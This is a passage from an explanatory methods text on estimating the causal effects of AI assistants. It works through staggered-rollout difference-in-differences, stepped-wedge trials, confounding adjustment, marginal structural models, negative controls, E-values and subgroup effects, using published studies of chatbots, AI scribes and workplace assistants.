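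Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed where such errors come from. The regression's answer is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups in which one gains access and the other's access doesn't change. In this example there are six:

| Wave gaining access | Compared with | Estimated effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March wave, still waiting | +2 | 10% |
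| February | April wave, still waiting | +4 | 20% |
| March | April wave, still waiting | +2 | 20% |
| March | February wave, already has access | −3 | 20% |
| April | February wave, already has access | −6 | 20% |
| April | March wave, already has access | −2 | 10% |

The −6 is the difference between two changes in success rate. The April wave's rate rises by 2 points when it gets access, while the February wave's rises by 8 points, from an average of 54% in February and March to 62% in April. The assistant caused the February wave's rise, but the regression subtracts it from the April wave's as if the April wave would have improved by 8 points without the assistant.

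If the effect were a constant 2 points, all six comparisons would give 2 and the regression would be right. If the effect started at 6 points and faded to 4 and then 2, the regression would give 7, more than the effect in any month. The regression could therefore overstate even the peak effect of an assistant whose appeal wears off.

In *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, Goodman-Bacon (2019) advises researchers to keep using difference-in-differences but to stop summarizing a changing effect with a single number. An event-study plot often works instead, especially if many people never get access, but it can mislead when the effect develops differently across waves.

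### Comparing only with people still waiting

The repair is to choose the comparisons first. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each wave g in each month t. They take the wave's change since its last month without access and subtract the change among people who don't have access. Their main version uses people who never get it. When everyone eventually does, the people still waiting can take their place:

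Effect(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | wave g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | still waiting in month t]

In the example, this correctly gives 2 points for the February wave in February, 6 for the same wave in March, and 2 for the March wave in March. Researchers can then average these estimates in whatever way suits their question, such as by months of use.

The method gives no estimate for April, because nobody is still waiting by then. The 12-point effect is in the data, but recovering it requires further assumptions. Goodman-Bacon warns that estimates of this kind tend to favour short-run effects, which matters if an assistant takes months to change someone's life.

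### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomize the order of the waves and continue until everybody has the treatment. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* reports such a trial in ten hospitals. After 24 weeks in which none had the new program, another hospital adopted it every two weeks, in random order. The electronics manufacturer in the earlier GitHub Copilot study similarly invited teams of developers at random over six weeks.

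The design appeals to organizations that plan to give everyone the treatment anyway. *TREATment of Lower Respiratory Tract Infection in Selected Hospitals*, the protocol for a trial in Sri Lanka, adds that hospital wards are more willing to take part, and less likely to drop out, if they know they will eventually get the treatment. According to *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Guided Intervention (MINDxYOU) for Reducing Stress*, the design is particularly suitable when harm is very unlikely or there is strong evidence of benefit. Companion chatbots may not meet either condition. The ethics section discusses whether making people wait is fair.

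The analysis can go wrong even when the order is randomized. More people have the treatment in later months, so researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changes over time. To do this, many assume that the effect is constant. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) makes this assumption in its main analysis of a palliative-care trial in 11 hospitals, and notes that the assumption would fail if the care teams got better at handling the extra patients. In the job-center example, the regression gives −0.6 even if a lottery set the order.

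Randomizing the rollout order of a few large groups gives little protection against chance findings. Three regions can go in only six possible orders, so even if the assistant has no effect, there is a one-in-six chance that the order used will give the most extreme result of the six.

### Customer-support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of an AI rollout in waves, analyzed data on 5,172 workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and links to documentation, which workers could ignore.

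Workers needed a three-hour online training session to get access to the assistant, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers chose who went when, and they tried to send teammates to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. This resembles an order set by logistics, but managers could also have favored stronger workers. Workers who got the assistant resolved 2.0 chats an hour before they had it and 2.5 afterwards, compared with 1.7 among those who never got it. So 0.3 of the final gap of 0.8 existed before the assistant.

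After adjusting for each worker's usual performance, months of experience and the calendar month, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that access to the AI assistant raised output by 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%. Their two-way fixed-effects regression probably introduced little bias from comparisons with workers who already had access. The effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level, and about two-thirds of the workers never got access and could serve as controls throughout. Newer methods that avoid such comparisons mostly gave larger estimates.

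The researchers also addressed favoritism by using the date the first person in a worker's team got access as an instrument for that worker's own date. The estimate rose to 0.55 chats an hour, which is evidence against the idea that managers' choices inflated the original result. But the estimate nearly doubled with the change of method, so it isn't very precise. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers couldn't identify the control group, so they compared the 22 workers with access to everyone else without it. The effect was similar, though this comparison lacks most of the protection against bias that randomization gave the pilot.

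New and less skilled workers gained most. People with less than a month's experience resolved about 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with over a year's experience showed no gain. Output rose by 36% in the least skilled fifth of workers and didn't detectably change in the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, but it would not explain why output rose at every skill level in the raw data.

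*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a field experiment at Alibaba, where AI help made the weakest fifth of customer-service workers respond about 12% faster and the strongest fifth about 9% slower.

The employer wants more chats per hour, but a worker benefits only if she shares in the gain. Managers told the researchers that bonuses make up 20% to 40% of typical take-home pay and depend partly on output. If bonuses were 30% of pay and rose in proportion to output, a 15% gain would raise take-home pay by 4.5%. The company could also raise its targets, and workers would then do more work for the same pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay.

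They did find that customers were more polite to workers with the assistant and asked for a supervisor less often, and that fewer workers quit, especially new ones. These outcomes are closer to daily life. Lower turnover is a hopeful sign in a job known for hostile customers and night shifts, but it doesn't show that workers were happier overall, because someone who stays when the job becomes bearable may miss a better one.

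### Grades, exhaustion and income

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students in a mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. A random half got access to an AI system after their first midterm exam, and the rest got it after their second. The system included a chatbot and a tool that commented on students' own proof attempts.

While only the early group had access to the AI, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but the groups didn't differ significantly on the second midterm, which students took without AI. If the trial had measured only homework, access would have looked beneficial, although the extra points may have reflected the AI's reasoning more than the students'.

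Students may still have learned from the system, despite the exam result. With about 75 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjustment for earlier scores. Students could also use other AI tools outside exams, which would shrink any difference between the groups. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which did not use a staggered rollout, found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams without AI. The smaller trial could easily have missed a gain of that size.

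The closest example for well-being is a stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, say the software company provided no funding. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the trial randomized 66 practitioners individually and lasted 24 weeks. With the scribe, they spent about 22 minutes less a day on documentation, and their scores for exhaustion and detachment at work fell by 0.44 points (p < .001). Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points (p = .04). The review lists this increase as non-significant, presumably because the trial set a stricter threshold than usual.

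Less exhaustion is a real benefit to clinicians, but the scores may be inaccurate because the practitioners rated themselves and knew whether they had the scribe. People still waiting for a popular tool might also feel more fed up with paperwork than if nobody had offered it, which would exaggerate the benefit.

No staggered rollout of a general-purpose assistant appears to have measured job finding, income or life satisfaction. The best evidence on income comes from a different design. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked Danish workers' chatbot use to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports difference-in-differences estimates based on employers' policies, which rule out effects larger than about 1%. These results suggest that a 15% rise in output may not lead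 to a similar rise in pay.

### Anticipation, updates and the last wave

People waiting for the assistant may change their behavior because they know it is coming. Suppose Ana is in the April wave and puts off her job applications in March so the assistant can help with them. If enough people do this, the April wave's success rate in March might fall from 50% to 47%. The estimates for March would then rise from 6 to 9 points for the February wave and from 2 to 5 points for the March wave, even though the assistant had not helped anyone more. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out that the notation behind these estimators rules out anticipation. Job centers can limit anticipation by announcing each wave's date at short notice.

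The assistant may also change during the rollout. If the company releases a better model in March, the February wave's improvement from 2 to 6 points could come from the new model instead of practice. But the March wave also gained 2 points in its first month, and it should have gained more than that if the new model were much better for everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar comparison and found similar effects in earlier and later waves, which may have used different versions. Such comparisons can't detect an update that helps only experienced users.

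Once the last wave gets access, no comparison group remains. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that researchers then have no data for estimating what would have happened in later months without the treatment. At Carnegie Mellon, this happened after the second midterm. Chen and colleagues found that every additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm, and they recommend against using chatbots as tutors. But by then students were choosing how much to use it, and those with less confidence in their own ability used it more. The analysis adjusted for confidence and earlier scores, but this adjustment may not remove all the confounding by indication.

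Public launches often leave no group still waiting for access. ChatGPT became available to most students at once, so researchers have had to look for other comparisons. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Hausman and colleagues studied about 36,000 students in Israel. They compared courses graded mainly on take-home work with other courses, before and after ChatGPT's release. Grades rose 0.6 to 1.3 points more, out of 100, in the take-home courses. The researchers attribute this difference to AI doing some of the students' work.

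Researchers can measure effects only over the time between the first and last waves. A company that launches over six weeks can learn only about the first six weeks of use. To find out whether an assistant helps people keep a job or repair a marriage, the company would have to make some people wait a year or more, and many of them would probably start using a rival assistant before then.

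## Adjusting observational data for users' circumstances

Most people who use an assistant did not join a trial, lose access in a ban or wait for a rollout. Researchers have only a record of who used an assistant, what else was happening in their lives and how things turned out. Adjustment worked in the first section's example, which had only one confounder. With real data, analysts have to work out which variables are confounders and then assume they have measured all the important ones, which the data can't confirm.

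### Drawing the causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Suppose researchers want to know whether using an assistant changes how lonely Ana is six months later. They draw an arrow from use to loneliness, then add whatever else might be connected to either one:

| Variable | Arrows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Losing her job before she started using the assistant | To use and to loneliness | Adjust for it |
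| Time she spends with friends after starting | From use, and to loneliness | Leave it out |
| Joining an online forum about chatbot dependence | From use and from loneliness | Leave it out |

Job loss is a confounder, and distress usually is too. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of young Americans about seeking such advice from AI, and people who do so are presumably distressed beforehand.

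Time with friends is a mediator, a step through which use could affect loneliness. If using the assistant makes Ana lonelier because she sees her friends less, comparing her with non-users who see their friends just as little would hide the harm.

If people join a forum either because they use chatbots heavily or because they are lonely, membership is a collider, a variable that both chatbot use and loneliness affect. The members who aren't heavy users will mostly be lonely, so heavy users will look less lonely than other members even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Researchers who recruit participants from such a forum introduce this bias into their sample.

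Measuring confounders before use begins avoids most of these mistakes, because the assistant can't have changed them yet.

### Matching, weighting and regression

In the example of 1,000 people, 80% of the struggling people and 20% of the others use the assistant. An analyst who knows which people were struggling can adjust for this in three ways.

Matching pairs each user with a non-user in the same circumstances. There are 400 struggling users but only 100 struggling non-users, so each of those non-users appears in four pairs. Users succeed 47% of the time and the matched non-users 38%, so the effect on users is 9 percentage points.

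Weighting makes users and non-users each resemble the whole population. Each user counts 1/e times and each non-user 1/(1 − e) times, where e is the share of people in the same circumstances who use the assistant. A struggling user counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a user who isn't struggling counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 400 struggling users and the 100 other users then each count as 500 people. The weighted success rates are 57.5% for users and 50% for non-users, the same as in the imaginary trial that assigned the assistant at random.

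Regression fits an equation that predicts success from both use and struggling. A regression that estimates a single effect gives most weight to circumstances in which users and non-users are evenly balanced. Here the estimate is also 7.5 points, partly because the split between users and non-users happens to be equally uneven among people who are struggling and people who aren't.

People differ in dozens of ways, so exact matches are rare. Analysts often combine all the measured confounders into a propensity score, a person's estimated chance of using the assistant given those confounders. They can then match people with similar scores or use the scores as e in the weights. The method needs overlap, meaning that people in every set of circumstances have some chance of using the assistant and some chance of not using it. If every struggling person used it, there would be no data on how struggling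 people do without it. If only 1% of some group used it, each of those users would get a weight of 100, and a few unusual people could determine the result.

Adjustment can leave much of the bias in place if a confounder is poorly measured, even when the causal graph is right. Suppose the survey's question about struggling classifies 80% of people correctly. Among people it labels as struggling, 42% of users and 50% of non-users succeed. Among the rest, 57.5% of users and 68% of non-users do. The raw gap is −15 points and the adjusted estimate is −9, but the true average effect is +7.5. Adjusting for a fairly accurate measure of the only confounder has removed only about a quarter of the bias, so the assistant still looks harmful.

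### When use changes the distress that drives it

Ordinary adjustment also fails when an assistant's effects influence whether people use it later. Suppose 1,600 people start in similar circumstances and half of them use an assistant for a month. The assistant helps, so 25% of users are distressed at the end of the month, compared with 50% of non-users. In the second month, 75% of distressed people and 25% of the others use the assistant, regardless of whether they used it in the first. At the end of the second month, 40% of the people who were distressed after the first month are doing well, compared with 80% of the rest, and using the assistant in the second month makes no difference to anyone.

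If everyone had used the assistant throughout, 70% would be doing well. If nobody had, 60% would. The true effect is therefore +10 points, but an analyst who compares people who used it in both months with people who never did would see this:

| | Used in both months | Never used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed after month 1 | 150 people | 100 people | |
| Not distressed after month 1 | 150 people | 300 people | |
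| Doing well, raw comparison | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Doing well, adjusted for distress | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Doing well, weighted | 70% | 60% | +10 |

The raw comparison is wrong because distressed people were more likely to keep using the assistant. Ordinary adjustment compares people who were equally distressed after the first month. This removes the whole benefit, because the assistant worked by easing distress. The adjusted row shows the results when both groups have the mix of distress found among people who used the assistant in both months.

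A marginal structural model solves this problem with weights. Each person counts in inverse proportion to the chance of having done what they did, given their history up to that point:

weight = product over all months of 1 / P(this month's choice | past use, past distress)

Everyone had the same chance of using the assistant in the first month, so only the second month matters here. Distressed people who used it again did what 75% of distressed people did, so each counts 1/0.75 = 1.33 times. Users who weren't distressed count 1/0.25 = 4 times. The 150 and the 150 then stand for 200 and 600, which is the mix of distress that the first month of use produced. The analyst fits a simple equation to the weighted data:

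E[outcome if use were a₁ in month 1 and a₂ in month 2] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

In the example, β₁ is 10 points and β₂ is zero. An early application, cited in *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026), estimated how the drug zidovudine affected the survival of men with HIV. Doctors tended to prescribe it when a patient's immune-cell count had fallen, and the drug could raise that count, so the count had the same role as distress in the example.

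The method still assumes that the data include every important reason for using the assistant. Researchers also need to measure distress before each decision about whether to use it, which an annual survey can't do. The weights can also grow very large. Someone who had a 50% chance of making each month's choice would count 2¹² = 4,096 times after a year, although stabilized weights, a common variant, are smaller.

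### Imitating a trial with existing records

Many errors in observational studies come from design, and better statistics can't repair them. In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run and then follow it as closely as they can with existing data. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists seven things the protocol has to specify. For a study of job-seekers, they might be:

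| Part of the protocol | Choice |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who lost a job in the past month and haven't used an assistant for six months |
| Strategies | Start using an assistant this week, or don't use one for six months |
| Assignment | Treated as random among people with the same age, savings, occupation and distress |
| Follow-up | Six months from the week of eligibility |
| Outcome | In a job at six months |
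| Causal contrast | Effect of starting, whether or not people continue |
| Analysis | Weighting by propensity score |

Under the protocol, researchers start follow-up for both groups when people become eligible and choose a strategy. If they instead defined users as people who used an assistant for at least three months of their job search, nobody in that group could have found a job in the first three months, and the assistant would look less helpful than it was. In a study of survival, the same mistake would make a treatment look protective, because patients have to stay alive long enough to count as treated. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

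Excluding people who already use an assistant also prevents survivorship bias. Current users are those who haven't quit, so a study that begins with them misses many of the people the assistant disappointed or harmed.

Few people start in any one week, so researchers often emulate a series of trials, one beginning each month. Ana could be in the non-user group of the January and February trials and in the user group of the March trial. If the researchers want to estimate the effect of continuous use instead of starting, they also have to adjust for people who switch strategies, usually with weights like those described above.

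None of this removes unmeasured confounding. The row on assignment states an assumption, and *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* stresses that emulation only approximates randomization.

### What chat logs record, and when

Chat logs seem ideal for measuring confounders. If Ana writes in her first message that she has lost her job, can't sleep and is arguing with her husband, researchers learn more about why she came than they would from a questionnaire, and they know when she wrote it.

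However, non-users have no logs, so researchers can use this record only to compare users with each other, such as people who got different models. Nearly all of the log dates from after use began. If one model asks about feelings more than another, its users will write more about their feelings and may look more distressed. Adjusting for those messages would compare people who weren't alike at the start. If the assistant calms Ana and her later messages show it, adjusting for them would remove part of the benefit from the estimate, as in the example with two months of use. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) cites work on a related problem, treatment leakage, in which text that researchers use to measure confounders also contains information about the treatment.

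Gaps in the log are also hard to interpret. A month without messages may mean that Ana feels better, has moved to another assistant or has given up on getting help. An analysis that treats her last message as typical of the following month could make her seem better or worse off than she was. Medical records have the same weakness, because patients see a doctor more often when they are ill.

Researchers can avoid most of this by using only what people wrote before the comparison begins. When comparing two models, they would use the first message, written before either model has replied. When studying a new memory feature, they would use messages from before its launch. This discards most of the log, but the model or feature under study couldn't have influenced what remains.

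### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC trial of the chatbot Sam, followed people for much longer than that trial did in an observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). According to Hedrih (2026), 2,149 adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys over 12 months, and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice about life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

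The surveys measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection. The results differed:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict later loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant association |

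Studies that follow the same people over time can separate between-person associations from within-person ones. Suppose Ana scores about 60 out of 100 for loneliness and talks to a chatbot four days a week, while Ben scores about 30 and uses one once a week. Between the two of them, more chatbot use goes with more loneliness. But if Ana's score falls to 57 after months when she uses the chatbot more than usual and rises to 63 after months when she uses it less, more use goes with less loneliness for her. Within-person analysis compares each person with themselves, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same during the study, such as shyness or a difficult childhood.

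It doesn't remove the influence of things that change, such as the approaching divorce mentioned in the first section. Folk and Dunn asked about life events such as breakups and moves to rule out such explanations. Breakups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. However, a failing marriage that hasn't ended would not appear among these events.

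In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the split result by saying that social connection is closer to a stable part of people's self-image and therefore harder to shift. That is plausible, but the split could also be due to chance, since one of two measures gave a significant result in an exploratory analysis. There may also be an effect on connection that is too small for the study to detect. The article also says that increased chatbot use "led to" more isolation, a stronger claim than Folk and Dunn make in their abstract, where they urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer because both measures agree, although it is also observational.

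### Companion users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* followed people who were already using Character.AI. It measured how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey a year later, when heavier users had lower well-being. The analysis adjusted for initial well-being, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform.

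The full title says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the main association is between use and well-being measured in the same survey. People whose lives got worse during the year may have used chatbots more as a result. Intensity of use at the start was measured before the outcome, and its direct association with well-being a year later was −0.03 standard deviations (p = .51). Its indirect association, through later use, was also −0.03 (p = .025), but the link between later use and well-being again relies on answers given at the same time.

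The abstract also says that the links with well-being were "mainly explained" by less time with other people in person, but the published estimates don't support "mainly". A person one standard deviation higher in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of such time went with 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.024, compared with a remaining direct association of −0.06, so time with others accounts for less than a third of the total. The researchers seem to have relied on the direct association not being statistically significant (p = .074), but a non-significant association can still be the larger part of the total. They also measured time with others only at the second survey, so low well-being could have led people to spend less time with others.

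The study lacked the clear starting point that a target trial requires. Everyone had already used Character.AI for over a month, and about half for more than a year. The study also had no group of non-users, although 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero.

The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start, and about 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of well-being. To adjust for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and accounts for unmeasured traits linked to it. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel, much like an instrumental variable. The best candidate here was the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, the website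 that recruited participants. It strongly predicted who returned, but people who complete many paid surveys may also be short of money or spend more time alone, so it may be related to well-being too.

### Voluntary use inside a randomized trial

An experiment can produce observational results, as in the trial by MIT and OpenAI mentioned in the section on holdouts. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and studied outcomes such as loneliness and socializing with real people. They randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had. Participants sent over 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

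An early version of the paper attracted attention for reporting differences between text and voice. As Li and colleagues note, the updated version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Headlines about such a trial can easily misreport the second finding as a randomized result.

The trial randomly assigned Ana to type or talk to ChatGPT, but she chose how long to use it. If she had a bad week, she may have used it every evening and also reported more loneliness at the end. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would account for differences that existed before the trial, but not for a bad week in the middle of it.

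Researchers could test the finding better by randomizing the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and asking others for forty, than by using the assigned condition (talking or typing) as an instrument for time spent. Talking may affect people differently from typing even if they spend the same number of minutes on it, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

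### Negative controls

Researchers can look for hidden confounding by repeating an analysis with a negative control outcome, which the assistant can't have changed but the suspected confounders would affect. If daily users of ChatGPT were already more depressed in 2019, three years before its release, something other than ChatGPT caused that difference. The pre-ChatGPT complaints in the CFPB study served a similar purpose.

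A negative control exposure has the same suspected confounders as the exposure being studied but shouldn't affect the outcome. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* used UK medical records to study shingles vaccination and dementia, then repeated the analysis with flu vaccination. If both vaccines seem equally protective, the likely reason is the healthy adherer effect. In the AI Security Institute's trial, hobby conversations served as the same kind of control for personal advice.

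In the student survey *Beyond Frequency*, using AI for chat or company was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms (a standardized coefficient of 0.039), but so was using it for programming (0.057) and for writing (0.060). The programming result is a rough negative control, because programming with AI isn't an obvious cause of depression. Heavy workloads could explain the associations with programming and writing. If confounding can produce an association as large as the one for programming, the smaller one for companionship is weak evidence that companion chatbots cause depression.

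Perlis and colleagues checked whether frequent AI use in their survey was simply a sign of spending a lot of time online. How often people used AI had no correlation with how often they used social media, and adjusting for social media use did not change the link between AI use and depression. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This is evidence against explanations that would apply to every kind of AI use, such as unhappy people being more interested in technology, but the same pattern would also appear if depressed people turned to AI for personal help.

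A negative control is informative only if it shares the confounders that matter. Finding no sign of bias with flu vaccination as the control is little evidence against a confounder that affects only shingles vaccination.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

VanderWeele and Ding's E-value puts a number on this question. It is the minimum strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both use and the outcome to explain away a result, beyond the confounders already measured. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

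E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 2 + √2, or about 3.4. For a risk ratio below 1, analysts take its inverse first.

Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.29 for at least moderate depression among daily AI users (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46). The odds are the chance of being depressed divided by the chance of not being depressed, so 29% higher odds don't mean a 29% higher risk. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios when an outcome is rare, but 26.5% of the respondents had at least moderate symptoms. For outcomes that affect 15% of people or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. The approximate risk ratio here is √1.29 = 1.136, which gives an E-value of 1.136 + √(1.136 × 0.136), or about 1.53.

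The square root is a rule of thumb that works best when about half of people have the outcome. Since 25.9% of less frequent users were depressed, we can also convert the odds ratio directly: 1.29 / (1 − 0.259 + 0.259 × 1.29) = 1.20. The choice makes a noticeable difference:

| Method | Risk ratio | E-value | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.29 | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| Square root | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
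| Direct conversion | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.45 |

The last column applies the formula to the confidence limit nearest to no effect. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* treats this figure as the more important one because it shows how much confounding would make the result statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Earlier depression, which Perlis and colleagues didn't measure, could plausibly be strong enough. Suppose 20% of less frequent users had been depressed before they ever tried AI, and that people with earlier depression are three times as likely as others to be depressed now. If 30% of daily users had been depressed before trying AI, their current risk would be 1.14 times that of less frequent users even if AI had no effect, which matches the square-root estimate. To produce a ratio of 1.20, 34% of daily users would need to have been depressed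 earlier. Nobody knows the true figures, but a gap of that size wouldn't be surprising if depressed people look for help from chatbots.

An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists, and it doesn't cover every kind of bias. For example, people chose to join the survey panels, and depressed people who use AI may have been more willing to join than depressed people who don't. Two moderate confounders could also jointly explain away an association, even if neither is strong enough alone. A question about diagnoses before 2022 would have let Perlis and colleagues adjust for earlier depression directly, although people who are depressed now may remember their past as worse than it was.

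## Who benefits and who is harmed

Even if the depression survey in the previous section had measured every confounder, it would only have given an average effect over thousands of people. As the first section's example showed, an average can hide harm to some people, and it can even be zero when large gains and losses cancel. Someone deciding whether to offer an assistant to patients or employees also needs to know about heterogeneous effects, meaning how the effect differs between people and whether the assistant helps some and harms others.

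### Conditional average effects

A conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share certain characteristics x, such as their age or income:

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x]

In the first section's example, the average effect is 10 points for struggling people and 5 points for everyone else. Researchers can estimate the effect for struggling people by comparing the trial's two groups among those people only, provided they recorded before assignment who was struggling. The result is still an average. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) point out in *Honesty in Causal Forests* that effects also vary for reasons that the recorded characteristics don't predict.

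Testing many subgroups, like testing many outcomes, makes chance findings likely. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, explain that clinical trial protocols must therefore name the subgroups in advance.

Subgroup comparisons also need far more people. In a trial with N people, half of them in each arm, the standard error of the average effect is 2/√N standard deviations. Within one half of the sample, such as the women, it is 2/√(N/2), or about 2.8/√N. The difference between women and men combines two such errors, which gives 4/√N. Since the standard error has doubled, the trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect. Differences between subgroups are often smaller than that:

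| What the trial should detect (in standard deviations) | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.1 | 3,200 |
| Difference of 0.1 between two halves of the sample | 12,800 |
| Difference of 0.05 between two halves of the sample | 51,200 |
| Difference of 0.1 between a tenth of the sample and the rest | About 35,600 |

People often note that an effect is significant in one group but not in the other, without testing the difference between the groups. Suppose the effect is 0.12 among women and 0.06 among men, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the effect among women is significant, but the difference between the two effects has a p-value of about .40.

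### Students from less developed countries

In the Stanford coding course, the offer of GPT-4 lowered exam participation overall, but Nie and colleagues found that it raised participation among students from 16 countries with low scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and living standards. Of 111 such students with the offer, 42.3% took the exam, compared with 27.5% of 69 without it. The gain of 14.8 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 29.0 and a p-value of .045. The p-value rises to .68 after correction for the paper's 15 tests, but the abstract still presents the increase as a finding.

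With only 180 students, an estimate had to reach about 14 points to be significant even before correction, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate any modest effect. The increase is also too large for use of the tool to explain. Only 16 of the 111 students used GPT-4, so even if all 16 took the exam because of it, participation would have risen by only 14.4 points.

The evidence that these students responded differently from the others is somewhat stronger. Participation among the others fell by about 4.9 points, so the two effects differ by nearly 20 points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of .007 for that difference, or .10 after the same correction. That justifies repeating the experiment with many more students from these countries, but it's too early for a university there to expect a chatbot to raise participation.

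### Long-time ChatGPT users

During the two-week break from ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts for longer. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports a difference of −0.109 standard deviations (p = .021). Daily time spent with AI made practically no difference (0.002, p = .965). If the −0.109 is per standard deviation of account age, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 standard deviations among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and hardly at all among people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer.

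The researchers had balanced the groups on both tenure and intensity of use before the trial, so they probably didn't choose these characteristics after seeing the results. The tenure result is also still statistically significant, though narrowly, after a strict correction for two tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a deeper part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more.

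However, people chose when to open their accounts. Early adopters may be more likely to work from home, for example, and a break from AI could affect them more for that reason. If the estimate for daily time was about as precise as the one for tenure, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.09 to +0.09, so daily time could still matter a good deal. The trial also excluded light users, so it can't show how they would respond.

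### An AI business mentor in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 mentor on 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. Owners could send the mentor any business question through WhatsApp, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners the mentor and the other 318 business training guides. Such guides rarely change how people run a business, but giving the control group something too reduces demand effects.

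Owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times over the next two months or so, and 97% completed all four later surveys. Before assignment, the researchers had registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives the current estimates in percentages:

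| Owners | Effect, 2024 version (standard deviations) | 95% interval, 2024 version | Effect, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Not significant |
| Weaker businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% worse |
| Stronger businesses | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | Possibly over 15% better |

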